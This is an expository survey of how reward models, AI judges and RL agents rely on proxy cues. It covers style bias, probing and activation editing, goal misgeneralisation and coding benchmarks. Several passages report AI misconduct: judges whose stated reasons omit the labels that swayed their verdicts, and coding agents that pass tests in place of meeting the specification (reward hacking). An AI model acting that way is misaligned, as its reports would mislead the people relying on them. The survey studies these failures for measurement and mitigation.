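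The ratio $b/c$ compares the average effect of style on the reward with that of correctness. For the 2024 Skywork model, a more elaborate style had a larger effect than correctness. For its successor, the effect of style was about a quarter as large as that of correctness. The successor improved mainly because it distinguishes correct from incorrect answers much better, while its response to style fell by less than half. Reweighting instead cut the response to style by two-thirds and made the model slightly less sensitive to correctness. The model gained 14.2 points on Hard but lost 14.0 points on Easy, where style had been helping. Wang, Donoway and Murfet chose the weights using losses on the benchmark itself, so their result is weaker evidence about performance on other tests. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 7.3 points on Hard from editing reward models'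 internal activations.

### When the more informative answer is wrong

Subtracting Hard accuracy from Easy accuracy gives a simple measure of bias, and researchers have applied the same idea to natural answers. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied models that judge answers to questions about images. They had GPT-4o decide which of two answers was more informative, based on its helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail, without seeing the image. They then calculated

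$$\text{informativeness bias} = \text{Acc}_{\text{more informative answer is better}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{less informative answer is better}},$$

where "better" means preferred by human annotators. Length bias is the same difference with "longer" in place of "more informative".

As a judge, GPT-4o chose the better answer in 85.3% of pairs where that answer was more informative and in 26.3% of pairs where it was less informative, an informativeness bias of 59.0 points. Its length bias was 32.9 points. Among pairs of similar length, the informativeness bias was still 44.6 points, so it isn't just a preference for longer answers.

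The more informative answer was misleading in 32% of the original pairs, and on that mix several judges were over 65% accurate. When the researchers resampled the pairs so that it was misleading half the time, accuracy fell to around 55%, only slightly above chance. GPT-4o's two accuracies predict this drop:

$$0.68 \times 85.3 + 0.32 \times 26.3 = 66.4, \qquad 0.5 \times 85.3 + 0.5 \times 26.3 = 55.8.$$

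Always choosing the more informative answer would have scored 68% on the original pairs, more than any of the eight judges tested. The judges made little use of the images. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only one point without the images.

A large accuracy difference does not by itself prove over-reliance, because a judge that can hardly see the image should follow informativeness when the more informative answer is usually better. For example, an ideal observer might know that the more informative answer is better 68% of the time and have independent evidence from the image that would alone give 90% accuracy. This observer would be right on 94% of pairs when informativeness helps and 84% when it misleads, a difference of 10 points. If the image evidence alone gave only 60% accuracy, the figures would be 96% and 11%, a difference of 85 points.

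Zou and colleagues therefore needed to show that the judges could perceive evidence in the images that they did not use when judging. They give examples in which a model answered the question correctly when asked directly but chose the wrong answer as a judge. They also had judges correct both answers against the image, merge the corrections into one reference answer, and compare the original answers with it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.3% to 45.3% on the misleading pairs and from 85.3% to 90.1% on the others. Merely giving informativeness less weight would have lowered accuracy on the other pairs, so the procedure must have brought in evidence that the judge had been neglecting. The instructions may be partly at fault, since common judging prompts ask for depth and detail as well as accuracy.

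Selecting pairs by human vote creates another problem. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) collected 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred the shorter, less formatted answer. Five reward models agreed with those votes only 20% to 51% of the time, though the same models scored 45% to 60% on the Hard comparisons. But suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The 40% of votes for the shorter answer would all end up in such a test, and always choosing the longer answer, the rule that best predicts people's votes, would get every one of them wrong. *RM-Bench* avoids this by determining correctness separately from style.

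### When people follow the same cue

If people also respond to a surface cue, a reward model can match them perfectly and share their mistake. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, ran into this with models that judge recorded speech. They changed one property of a recording at a time and compared five judges with fifteen listeners:

| Altered recording | Judges preferred it | Listeners preferred it |
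|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Same meaning in richer wording | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Happy instead of neutral delivery | 53.1% | 40.7% |
| Sad instead of neutral delivery | 40.3% | 21.7% |

Compared with human listeners, the judges gave too much weight to richer wording and, if anything, slightly too little to loudness. Huo and colleagues still count loudness as a shortcut because turning up the volume doesn't improve the speech. They use listeners as the standard only for properties that might reasonably affect quality. Their controls also separate richness from duration. Adding silence to the concise recording or playing it twice didn't make judges prefer it (preference rates of 41% and 46%).

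A rule that requires a reward model's preference to differ from people's can't detect a fault they share. When He and colleagues searched for biases in reward models, they kept an attribute only if editing it in both directions moved the score as expected and the reward model's preference had differed from the human one. If people and the reward model both favor confidently stated errors, this search will not find that bias.

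Human raters seem to be misled by proxies such as an assertive tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write either assertively or cautiously and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed more errors than the researchers did, especially in assertive answers. They also marked errors in cautious answers more often than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers. In a separate test, the crowdworkers reported more factual errors when an answer appeared under the wrong question, which doesn't affect whether its statements are true. Apparently, a bad overall impression of an answer affects how people judge its details.

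Such votes are a poor standard for how much a reward model should respond to confidence. Expert labels are better, but they are expensive, and in both Hosking's and Bharadwaj's studies the experts were the researchers themselves. Another option is to give ordinary annotators more help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared three ways of collecting human labels by the average benchmark score of the reward models trained on them. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. Annotators who also had search engines, strong language models and detailed guidelines improved it by 3.2 points. This shows that the extra help made the labels more useful for training, but not directly that the annotators paid less attention to style.

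Verifiable answers are the firmest standard, but only some tasks have them. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model judges with expert labels on documents averaging over 9,000 tokens. When the judges had to decide whether a long piece of reasoning reached the correct final answer, a reference answer raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 60% to 89% and GPT-5.2's from 71% to 82%. When they had to decide which of two medical reviews was more insightful, a question with no answer key, reference material raised GPT-5.2's accuracy only from 41% to 44%.

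Researchers can also test for over-reliance without human votes, by making changes that should have no effect on the rating. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite passages while preserving their meaning, then asked four small models to rate how relevant each version was to a search query. The models showed no consistent preference between active and passive voice, but all four gave lower ratings to shortened passages. If the meaning is the same, any systematic change in the ratings is an error, however people would have voted. This test works for relevance because relevance depends on what a passage says. It can't settle whether a reward model overrates lists, because a list can make an answer better without changing its meaning.

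## Can reliance be read from a model's internals or its explanations?

Looking for a cue inside the network, or reading the reasons a language model gives for its answer, can help assess reliance, but neither measures it directly. Measuring reliance through behaviour takes more work, because someone has to build inputs in which only one cue changes.

### Encoded but unused

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a tiny example of information that a probe can find but the output doesn't depend on. A network takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and computes three hidden values:

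$$h_1 = i+j, \qquad h_2 = i+j+k, \qquad h_3 = k, \qquad \text{output} = 0\,h_1 + 1\,h_2 + 0\,h_3$$

Probes recover $i+j$ perfectly from $h_1$ and $k$ perfectly from $h_3$, but no change to $h_1$ or $h_3$ affects the output. The output depends on $i$, $j$ and $k$ only through $h_2$.

A probe can also learn a task that has little to do with the network. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a comparison by Voita and Titov, whose probes reached 97.5% accuracy on a real property and 91.9% on a control task. The two tasks differed much more in description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help. It was 85 kilobits for the real property and 470 for the control. Description length measures how easily a probe can extract a cue, so it is closer to a measure of availability than of reliance.

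### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier usually computes a weighted sum of the activations $h$ in the layer before it. Suppose those activations hold the intended signal $s$ along one direction, $u_s$, and the proxy $p$ along another, $u_p$. With last-layer weights $w$, the score is

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot (s\,u_s + p\,u_p) = (w \cdot u_s)\,s + (w \cdot u_p)\,p.$$

The terms in brackets are the cue weights. A probe of $h$ doesn't depend on $w$, so replacing $w$ doesn't change the result of any such probe, however much it changes the cue weights. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) likewise notes that retraining only the last layer doesn't make the spurious attribute any harder to decode.

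Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this with networks that had learned a proxy. They kept everything up to the last layer and trained a new last layer on a small set of examples in which the proxy was no longer linked to the label. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and proxy the model handles worst:

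| Task (proxy) | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| Hair colour of celebrities (gender) | 46.9%, 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences (negation words) | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (groups mentioned) | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

The networks had therefore learned the intended signal, but the proxy had more influence on their predictions. Average accuracy fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the proxy was useful.

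The Waterbirds result also bears on whether networks rely on the background because they can't detect the bird or because they weight it badly. In a separate run, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on data in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Grey backgrounds might make birds easier to detect, but the network with the retrained last layer reached 92.9% with the original backgrounds, so most of the problem was bad weighting. These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which may have taught them to recognise birds.

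A model's internals don't always contain the intended signal. In another test, the proxy was a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half of each image, and the intended signal was a harder picture in the bottom half. When the proxy always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still do well if the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the intended features well only when they are much less noisy than the spurious ones.

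The last layer accounts for only part of the preference for texture over shape. Retraining only that layer on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of paintings raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%. A new last layer can also use features that the old one ignored, so its accuracy shows which features the network could use, and the old layer's weights are needed to show which ones it did use.

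### Separate groups of units

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied how small networks store the two cues. Their inputs were strings of +1s and −1s. In one experiment the label was the product of ten entries, and the proxy, the product of four others, matched it 90% of the time. The hidden units split into one group with large weights on the proxy's entries and another with large weights on the signal's. The proxy group remained after the network had learned the signal. Retraining the last layer helped mainly by shrinking the weights on that group.

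Their analysis explains why the proxy's influence persists. Suppose the signal group adds $\gamma_s$ to the score of the right answer, and the proxy group adds $\gamma_p$ when the proxy matches the label and subtracts it otherwise. If the proxy matches with probability $\lambda$, the training loss is

$$-\lambda \log \sigma(\gamma_s + \gamma_p) - (1-\lambda)\log\sigma(\gamma_s - \gamma_p).$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\gamma_s = 5$, the loss is lowest when $\gamma_p$ is about 1.1. The right answer then scores 6.1 when the cues agree and 3.9 when they conflict. The network is right both times, so a conflict test that counts answers would find no reliance on the proxy, while the last-layer weights, or the score itself, would reveal it. (Qiu and colleagues write that the best $\gamma_p$ goes to zero as $\gamma_s$ grows without limit. By this formula it levels off at $\tfrac12\log 9$, which is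 also about 1.1.)

### Removing a direction

To find out whether a model uses what a probe has found, researchers can remove it and see whether the output changes. Fein and colleagues did this with their five reward models. They averaged the final activations for answers with a cue and for answers without it, took the difference as the cue's direction $d$ (scaled to length 1), and subtracted from each answer's activations whatever part lay along $d$. If the last layer is linear, this changes the score by

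$$-(d \cdot h)\,(w \cdot d).$$

A probe measures the first factor, how strongly the answer shows the cue. The second factor is how much the score depends on the direction that encodes the cue. If the second factor is zero, removing the cue does not change the score, even when the cue is perfectly encoded.

One of the cues was hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and all five preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged one. Removing the hedging direction reduced this bias in every model. Afterwards, the models tended to prefer the blunt version on questions where they ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version where they didn't. The method also worked for length and answer order, without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It didn't work well for sycophancy or for preferences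 for a particular language model's style. Behavioural tests had found these biases too, so an edit can fail because the cue doesn't lie along one direction, even though the model relies on it.

### Suppressing sparse features

A single unit in a model often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to separate them. Its encoder turns the model's activations into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from the few nonzero ones. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable property. Sun and colleagues used autoencoders that turn 4,096 activations into 131,072 features, of which about 34 to 50 are active at a time.

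To find the features tied to formatting, they

1. had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown formatting and the same answers in plain text,
2. picked the ten features in the first ten layers that rose most strongly and consistently with Markdown,
3. set those features to zero, rebuilt the activations, and let the reward model finish its calculation.

Across six reward models, accuracy on *RM-Bench* rose by an average of 7.3 points on Hard comparisons but fell by 5.1 points on Easy ones and about 1 point on Normal ones. Overall accuracy changed by −0.7 to +1.6 points, depending on the model.

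Estimating the effects of correctness ($c$) and style ($b$) from the Easy and Hard accuracies, as in the previous section, shows what the edit did:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | $c$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 2024 | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Skywork, ten features suppressed | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% | 0.49 | 0.91 |
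| Tulu 3, its own ten features suppressed | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Tulu 3, Skywork's ten features suppressed | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% | 0.21 | −0.10 |

In Skywork, the edit removed about a third of the effect of style and left the effect of correctness unchanged. Some effect of style should remain, since the elaborate answers in *RM-Bench* are also longer. In the last row, an edit using features chosen for Skywork went wrong in Tulu, removing more than half of its sensitivity to correctness even though Hard accuracy rose by 28 points.

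Rebuilding a model's activations changes its scores even when no feature is suppressed. In the layers that Sun and colleagues edited, rebuilding alone moved Skywork's scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average. The fairest baseline is therefore a model with rebuilt activations and all its features, but they compared the edited models with the originals.

They also argue that sparse features are necessary, because overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60% when they instead subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations. I think this is weak evidence, but only because the alternative crudely subtracts the same vector from every answer, including plain ones with no formatting to remove.

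 Fein and colleagues subtracted from each answer only as much of the direction as it contained, and accuracy held up.

Liu and colleagues show that the direction that represents an attribute may not be the best one to edit. They trained a sparse autoencoder with designated features for attributes such as length and confidence, then edited the last layers of five reward models. Editing along the autoencoder's own vector for an attribute raised accuracy on three bias tests by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, while editing along the direction in which activations varied with the attribute raised it by 6.0 to 15.7 points. But the latter direction also includes anything else that tends to accompany the attribute, such as the extra content in longer answers, so the larger gain doesn't measure reliance on the attribute alone.

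### Editing under 2% of neurons

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edited individual neurons associated with five surface cues: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. They used 500 examples from RewardBench to find the neurons whose activations correlated most strongly with each cue, positively or negatively, then fixed those neurons at their median values. This affected 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a small reward model, and 0.085% of those in FsfairX.

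| | GRM, before and after | FsfairX, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, all pairs | 88.96%, 89.13% | 86.68%, 86.80% |
| RewardBench, better answer is shorter | 89.34%, 89.42% | 77.93%, 78.02% |
| *RM-Bench*, Hard | 45.68%, 47.59% | 49.82%, 49.04% |
| Longer answer chosen when labelling new data | 54.85%, 51.71% | 63.19%, 63.35% |

Overall accuracy and most of the measures of bias barely changed. GRM's preference for longer answers shrank by about 3 points, and FsfairX's didn't shrink at all. FsfairX may rely little on these cues, or it may rely on them through neurons that the search missed. Choosing neurons by their correlation with a cue can miss the ones that matter for the score, because correlation shows that a neuron encodes the cue, not that it affects the score.

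### What an edit measures

Shinoda and colleagues describe their edit in terms of causal effects. If $m(x)$ is the state of the chosen neurons for answer $x$, and $m^*$ is their fixed state, the two comparisons are

$$\text{original} = r(x_1, m(x_1)) - r(x_2, m(x_2)), \qquad \text{edited} = r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*).$$

The difference between them is what those neurons contributed to the preference. It equals the model's reliance on the cue only if the neurons carry all of the cue's influence and nothing else.

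Model B, whose score is $0.3s + 0.7p$, shows what happens otherwise. Suppose it computes this score from two units, $h_1 = p + 0.2s$ and $h_2 = s$, as $0.7h_1 + 0.16h_2$. If a researcher finds that $h_1$ tracks the proxy and sets it to zero, the remaining score is $0.16s$. This removes the proxy but also nearly half the weight on the intended signal. On a typical input with label $+1$, the score falls by 0.77, but only 0.59 of that drop comes from the proxy. The damage doesn't show up in accuracy, because the sign of $0.16s$ is still right 90% of the time.

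The opposite error occurs if two units each carry half of the proxy's weight. Suppressing one of them leaves $0.3s + 0.35p$, so the measured effect is half the true one.

Real features can be just as mixed. Sun and colleagues selected one to represent formatting. It responds to Markdown headings and code blocks, but an automatic description linked it to instructions for installing software. Suppressing it could change how a reward model judges programming answers in ways unrelated to formatting. Testing the edited model on answers that differ in correctness but not in style can catch some of this damage.

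### Judges' explanations

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether six language-model judges, when explaining their verdicts, mentioned the cues that had influenced them. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5 and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair they added made-up labels, such as 2025 for one text's date and 1950 for the other's, and then swapped the labels. Other labels gave the source of the text or the author's education, age, gender or ethnicity.

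The *verdict shift* is how much more often a judge picks the first text under one labelling than under the other. If it picks the first text 65% of the time when that text has the newer date and 35% when it has the older one, the shift is 30 points. By the researchers' averages, the shift was about 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench, while the explanations mentioned the label 10% and 2% of the time. The individual results varied widely:

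| Judge | Label and dataset | Verdict shift | Explanations mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date, LitBench | 71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Date, ELI5 | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date, ELI5 | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education, LitBench | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity, ELI5 | −3 | 46% |

Many verdicts don't depend on the label, so even a judge that always reported the label's influence wouldn't mention it every time. But a shift of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed when the labels did, so GPT-4o should have mentioned the date in roughly 30% or more of its explanations, and it never did. *The Silent Judge* (2025), a similar earlier experiment, also found no mention of the labels in the explanations.

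The shift can be reasonable, since a date of 1950 is some reason to doubt a factual answer and the judges couldn't know that the labels were made up. The date is much weaker evidence about a story's quality, yet the average shift was larger for stories. All six judges are from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Why a missing mention proves little

The format of the test partly explains why the judge's reasons didn't mention dates or authors. The judge had to give its choice before a brief reason, and because a language model writes its output in order, the reason could not affect the choice. The ELI5 prompt also specified a verdict based on correctness and clarity, which discourages mentioning dates or authors. A judge can give a plausible reason of the requested kind whether or not that reason influenced the verdict.

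An explanation that mentions a proxy doesn't prove that the model relied on it, either. Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on ELI5, while its verdicts hardly changed. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) show a judge two summaries, falsely labeled to indicate which one came from a language model. For the cases where the verdict is the same as without labels, they measure how much the wording of the explanation changed. They found that false and meaningless labels could substantially change explanations.

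They also tested a procedure in which the judge first writes notes on each summary, citing passages from the source. The judge must then score the summaries from these notes alone, without revising them. This made both verdicts and explanations more stable when the labels changed. Writing the notes first doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation, since a label could still influence which passages the judge cites.

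### Checking internals and explanations against behaviour

Behavioural tests measure a cue's whole effect on the output, whichever units carry it, but they don't show how that effect arises. Studying internals can show whether a network failed to learn the intended signal or learned it but gave it too little weight, which determines whether a new last layer is enough to fix the problem. It can also show where a network detects a cue. Sun and colleagues found most formatting features in layers 1 to 3, and Shinoda and colleagues found most of the neurons that tracked surface cues in early layers. But both searches looked for units that respond to a cue, and the score may depend on the cue in other parts of the model.

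Internals can also help when a cue is hard to remove from the input. In the two-part images, Kirichenko and colleagues tried blacking out the half with the proxy digit. But a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network could treat the black half as evidence for a 1. Decoding the bottom half from the activations avoided that problem, but it showed only that the activations contained the information.

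The two kinds of evidence sometimes conflict. A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted photographs, then further on ordinary ones, had a shape bias of 20.5%, slightly below the standard network's 21.4%. Yet it did better than the standard network at marking out objects in images after further training, which suggests it had learned better shape features. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the last layer can favour texture even when the layers before it represent shape well.

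Explanations are most useful for suggesting cues that nobody thought to test. Qwen3-235B's explanations cite a text's date in some cases and the author's ethnicity in others, but swapping the dates has a real effect while swapping the ethnicities has almost none.

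## Which goal does an agent follow when proxy and intention part?

Unlike a reward model, which scores one answer at a time, an agent takes many actions in a row, and reinforcement learning rewards it for the outcomes. If pursuing a proxy earned the same reward as pursuing the intended goal throughout training, the agent may have learned to pursue either. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the proxy. An agent that wanders aimlessly in an unfamiliar maze has also failed to generalise, but it has lost its competence rather than pursued the wrong goal.

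### Levels that separate the two goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in randomly generated mazes, or *levels*. In one environment, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. The maze also contains a dish, which earns nothing, and touching either object ends the episode. When the cheese is on the dish, the same route is best for reaching both, so the mouse has to choose between them only when they are apart.

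Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return (total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less) of behaviour $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and let $\tilde R$ be the proxy goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every behaviour that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

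Otherwise the level is *distinguishing*. The definition deliberately treats the two goals differently, to separate levels where training can discourage pursuit of the proxy from non-distinguishing levels, where it can't.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents on levels that placed the cheese and dish independently. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go for the cheese once about 1% of the training levels were distinguishing. With a much smaller share, it tended to go for the dish. The mouse needed about 10% to learn to go for the cheese in a second environment, where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner and the proxy was "go to the corner".

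A simple bound explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always heads for the dish does as well as possible in non-distinguishing levels and loses at most 1 in each of the others, so

$$\text{average loss} \le (1-\alpha)\times 0 + \alpha \times 1 = \alpha.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1\%$, the mouse's average return is within 0.001 of the best possible. Training that stops this close to the optimum can leave the mouse with either goal, and the average return doesn't reveal which. When training continued past the usual 200 million steps, the mouse gradually stopped favouring the dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, but with lower shares even 1.5 billion steps helped only to a limited extent.

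The 1% threshold also depends on how available the dish is. The mouse's input is a stack of grids, with one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese, but the researchers had shown the dish's position in six identical grids. When they used only one, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Repeating the dish's position doesn't make it more predictive of reward, so the agent's choice of goal shows the same preference for an amplified cue that Hermann and colleagues found in classifiers.

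### Why both returns are needed

A low true return in distinguishing levels has two possible explanations. Suppose three mice each play 100 levels in which they could reach either object:

| | Reaches cheese | Reaches dish | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse 1 | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| Mouse 2 | 5 | 93 | 2 |
| Mouse 3 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

Mice 2 and 3 have the same true return. Only the proxy return shows that mouse 2 competently pursues the dish while mouse 3 is lost. A ratio like the one for shape bias would discard the last column and give mouse 3 a "cheese bias" of 56%.

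Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored their agents on the proxy goal, although they never trained the agents on it. When agents had a low true return in distinguishing levels, their proxy return was high, and they still did well in non-distinguishing levels. In some test levels the cheese is behind walls, so the true return should be compared with that of an agent trained only on distinguishing levels, not with a perfect score.

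The proxy isn't always easy to score. In a third environment, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. The proxy is collecting too many keys. Since the mouse does need some keys, the researchers recorded the average number it was carrying. In a level with at most three chests, it has no reason to carry more than three.

Their proposed remedy uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. An adversary keeps choosing high-regret training levels, which tend to be distinguishing levels if the agent pursues the proxy. When the researchers supplied the exact best return for each level, their strongest version resisted goal misgeneralisation at every nonzero share they tested. Regret has the advantage in training that nobody needs to know what the proxy is. As a measurement, however, it can't separate mouse 2 from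 mouse 3, because it is high for both, and the true return has the same limitation.

### Agents that learned two cues at once

The cheese and the dish are separate objects, but Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put both cues in a single object. They trained agents to reach a goal, such as a red cross, in small mazes that the agents saw as images. The agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step. In this example, the goal was always red and always a cross, so colour and shape were equally predictive. Which cue is the proxy depends on what the designer wants the agent to do. If the designer wants an agent that fetches red things, shape is the proxy.

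The researchers trained one agent on each of 12 possible goals, which combined three colours with four shapes. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which added 96 agents. Another 190 agents had a second, unrewarded object in the maze during at least one stage of training, for a total of 298.

Each agent faced two objects at a time, drawn from a set of 24 that included some with a new colour or shape. It played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. An agent trained on red crosses faces a cue conflict when the pair is a red diamond and a blue cross.

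To summarise the choices, Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ for each agent, using the Elo formula from chess:

$$\Pr(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. The option "neither object" also gets a score, fixed at zero. No set of scores would fit an agent that chose erratically. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training had not required this consistency, because most of these pairs never occurred in it.

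### From scores to cue weights

Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature, such as all the red ones, gives a value for that feature. If an object's score is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value, these values are cue weights. Suppose an agent values a cross 2.5 log-odds units more than a diamond, and red 1 unit more than blue. Offered a blue cross and a red diamond, it favours the cross by $2.5 - 1 = 1.5$ and chooses it $\sigma(1.5)$, or 82%, of the time. A cross can't be varied by degrees to find the point of subjective equality, but the choice frequencies provide a scale without it.

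Shape generally had more weight than colour. The cross had the most weight, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Brown and Young attribute the general preference for shape to the convolutional networks they used. This preference doesn't contradict the finding that such networks favour texture, since the icons here were a few pixels wide and in plain colours.

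Earlier goals continued to affect what an agent valued after it was trained on a new one. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still valued blue and diamonds highly. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained weight and the second goal's new feature gained little. An agent that learned to reach red diamonds and then red crosses came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of two goals could therefore change the final weights considerably, but only when the goals shared a feature.

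### Predicting the weights from training history

Brown and Young predict these weights by simulating a much simpler learner. It has one value for each of ten features, listed in $u$. The goal $\phi$ is a list with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere, so the goal's value is $\phi \cdot u$. Training stops when this reaches a target $T$, by which time the values have become

$$u_{\text{new}} = u + \frac{T - \phi \cdot u}{\phi^\top K \phi}\, K\phi.$$

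The fraction contains the shortfall, which is the value the goal still lacks. The table $K$ determines how the shortfall is divided among the features. Its diagonal entries show how easily each feature gains value, and the other entries show how training on one feature affects another. Brown and Young fitted a single $K$ to all their agents, with diagonal entries of 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black.

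With their fitted $K$, a start from zero and $T$ as the unit, the formula gives:

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.56 | 0.44 | −0.14 |
| Red cross | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.67 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The first two rows reproduce the exception described above, with red valued more than the diamond but less than the cross. In the last row, the first stage has already given a red cross a value of $0.56 - 0.14 = 0.42$, so the second stage adds only 0.58, about two-thirds of it to the cross. The agent ends up valuing diamonds more than crosses, although crosses were its most recent goal. By the same calculation, shape gets more of the value than colour for all twelve possible first goals except the red and blue diamonds.

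To see how much the simplification loses, Brown and Young compared several ways of predicting how often each agent would reach each object or neither. The mismatch is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction:

| Basis of the prediction | Fitted numbers | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all outcomes | 0 | 0.368 |
| Most recent goal only | 57 | 0.204 |
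| Whole training history | 57 | 0.151 |
| A value per feature, fitted to each agent's choices | 2,980 | 0.125 |
| A value per object, fitted to each agent's choices | 7,152 | 0.092 |

Adding a colour value to a shape value gives 88% of the improvement over chance that comes from giving every object its own value, so describing the agent by its cue weights loses fairly little. The whole history of goals predicts much better than the last goal alone. A version that ignored the order of the goals had a mismatch of 0.153, so order matters less than the individual examples suggest.

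The history-based method correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 88% of pairs, but only 79% when the researchers excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. It also predicted the preferences of agents with two training stages after being fitted only to agents with one. Each agent comes from a single training run, and all of them share one architecture and one kind of maze. Nobody has shown that goals as varied as a language model's break down into a few additive features.

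### Specifications and tests

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs. It usually receives a written specification of what the user wants and a set of tests that check some of it. Passing the tests is a proxy for meeting the specification, and normally a very informative one.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) records both returns on 30 large programming tasks. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests check the features in combination. The pass rate on the visible tests is the proxy return, and the pass rate on the hidden tests stands in for the true return. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained between the two pass rates, and these were larger for smaller models. The paper treats the gap as a measure of reward hacking. But combining features is harder than building them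 one at a time, so a weaker agent could show a gap even if it was trying to meet the specification.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by making the two goals incompatible. It alters the tests of existing programming tasks so that no program can both meet the specification and pass. For example, if the specification asks for a function that recognises primes, an altered test might pass only if the function rejects 7. Any pass then shows that the agent followed the tests over the specification, since an agent that is merely incompetent would fail.

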